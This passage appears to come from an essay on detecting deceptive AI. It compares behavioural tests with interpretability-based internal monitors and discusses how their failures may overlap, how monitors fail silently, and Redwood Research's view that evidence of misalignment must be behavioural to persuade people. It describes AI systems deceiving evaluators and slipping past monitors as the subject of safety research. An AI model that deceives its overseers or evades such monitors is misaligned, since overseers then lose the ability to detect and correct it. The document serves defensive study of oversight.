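Behavioural tests can miss deception. This is a good reason to develop internal methods, but it doesn't show that they will be reliable. Existing tools leave part of the representation unexplained, and their labels are often wrong even when no deception is involved. It would be inconsistent to reject behavioural tests for this reason and then accept internal tests with similar weaknesses.

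A more modest argument for using both kinds of test is that they may fail on different models. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and internal tests miss 20%. If the failures are independent, both miss only 2%. If the models best at passing behavioural tests are also the hardest to read internally, both could miss as many as 10%. The benefit depends on how much the failures overlap, which is hard to measure without a collection of dangerous models.

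Barez and colleagues similarly recommend interpretability as one of several layers of protection. They warn that an internal monitor can fail without producing an error message when a feature stops tracking its concept. They advise developers to keep checking the monitors on live data and to design systems that switch to cautious responses when a safeguard fails.

Internal evidence may also fail to persuade people, even if it is correct. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence that an AI system is deliberately doing something harmful, such as a probe's output, probably wouldn't convince enough people to withdraw the system or make other large sacrifices if no human could see what was wrong with its actions. Evidence for such a decision has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

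This is a prediction about how people will respond, and the essay doesn't support it with experiments. The essay also allows several uses for internal evidence that would persuade only specialists. A company's staff could tighten their precautions, researchers could use a robust detector to develop better training methods, and a prior commitment could require action when a detector gives a certain result.

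Redwood Research also suggests using internal methods to uncover behavioural evidence that would otherwise be hard to find. For example, if ablation shows that the threat detector depends on capital letters, the developer can predict that it will flag "BRING THE KNIFE" and pass "bring the knife". A moderator who knows nothing about sparse autoencoders can test the prediction by typing in both messages.
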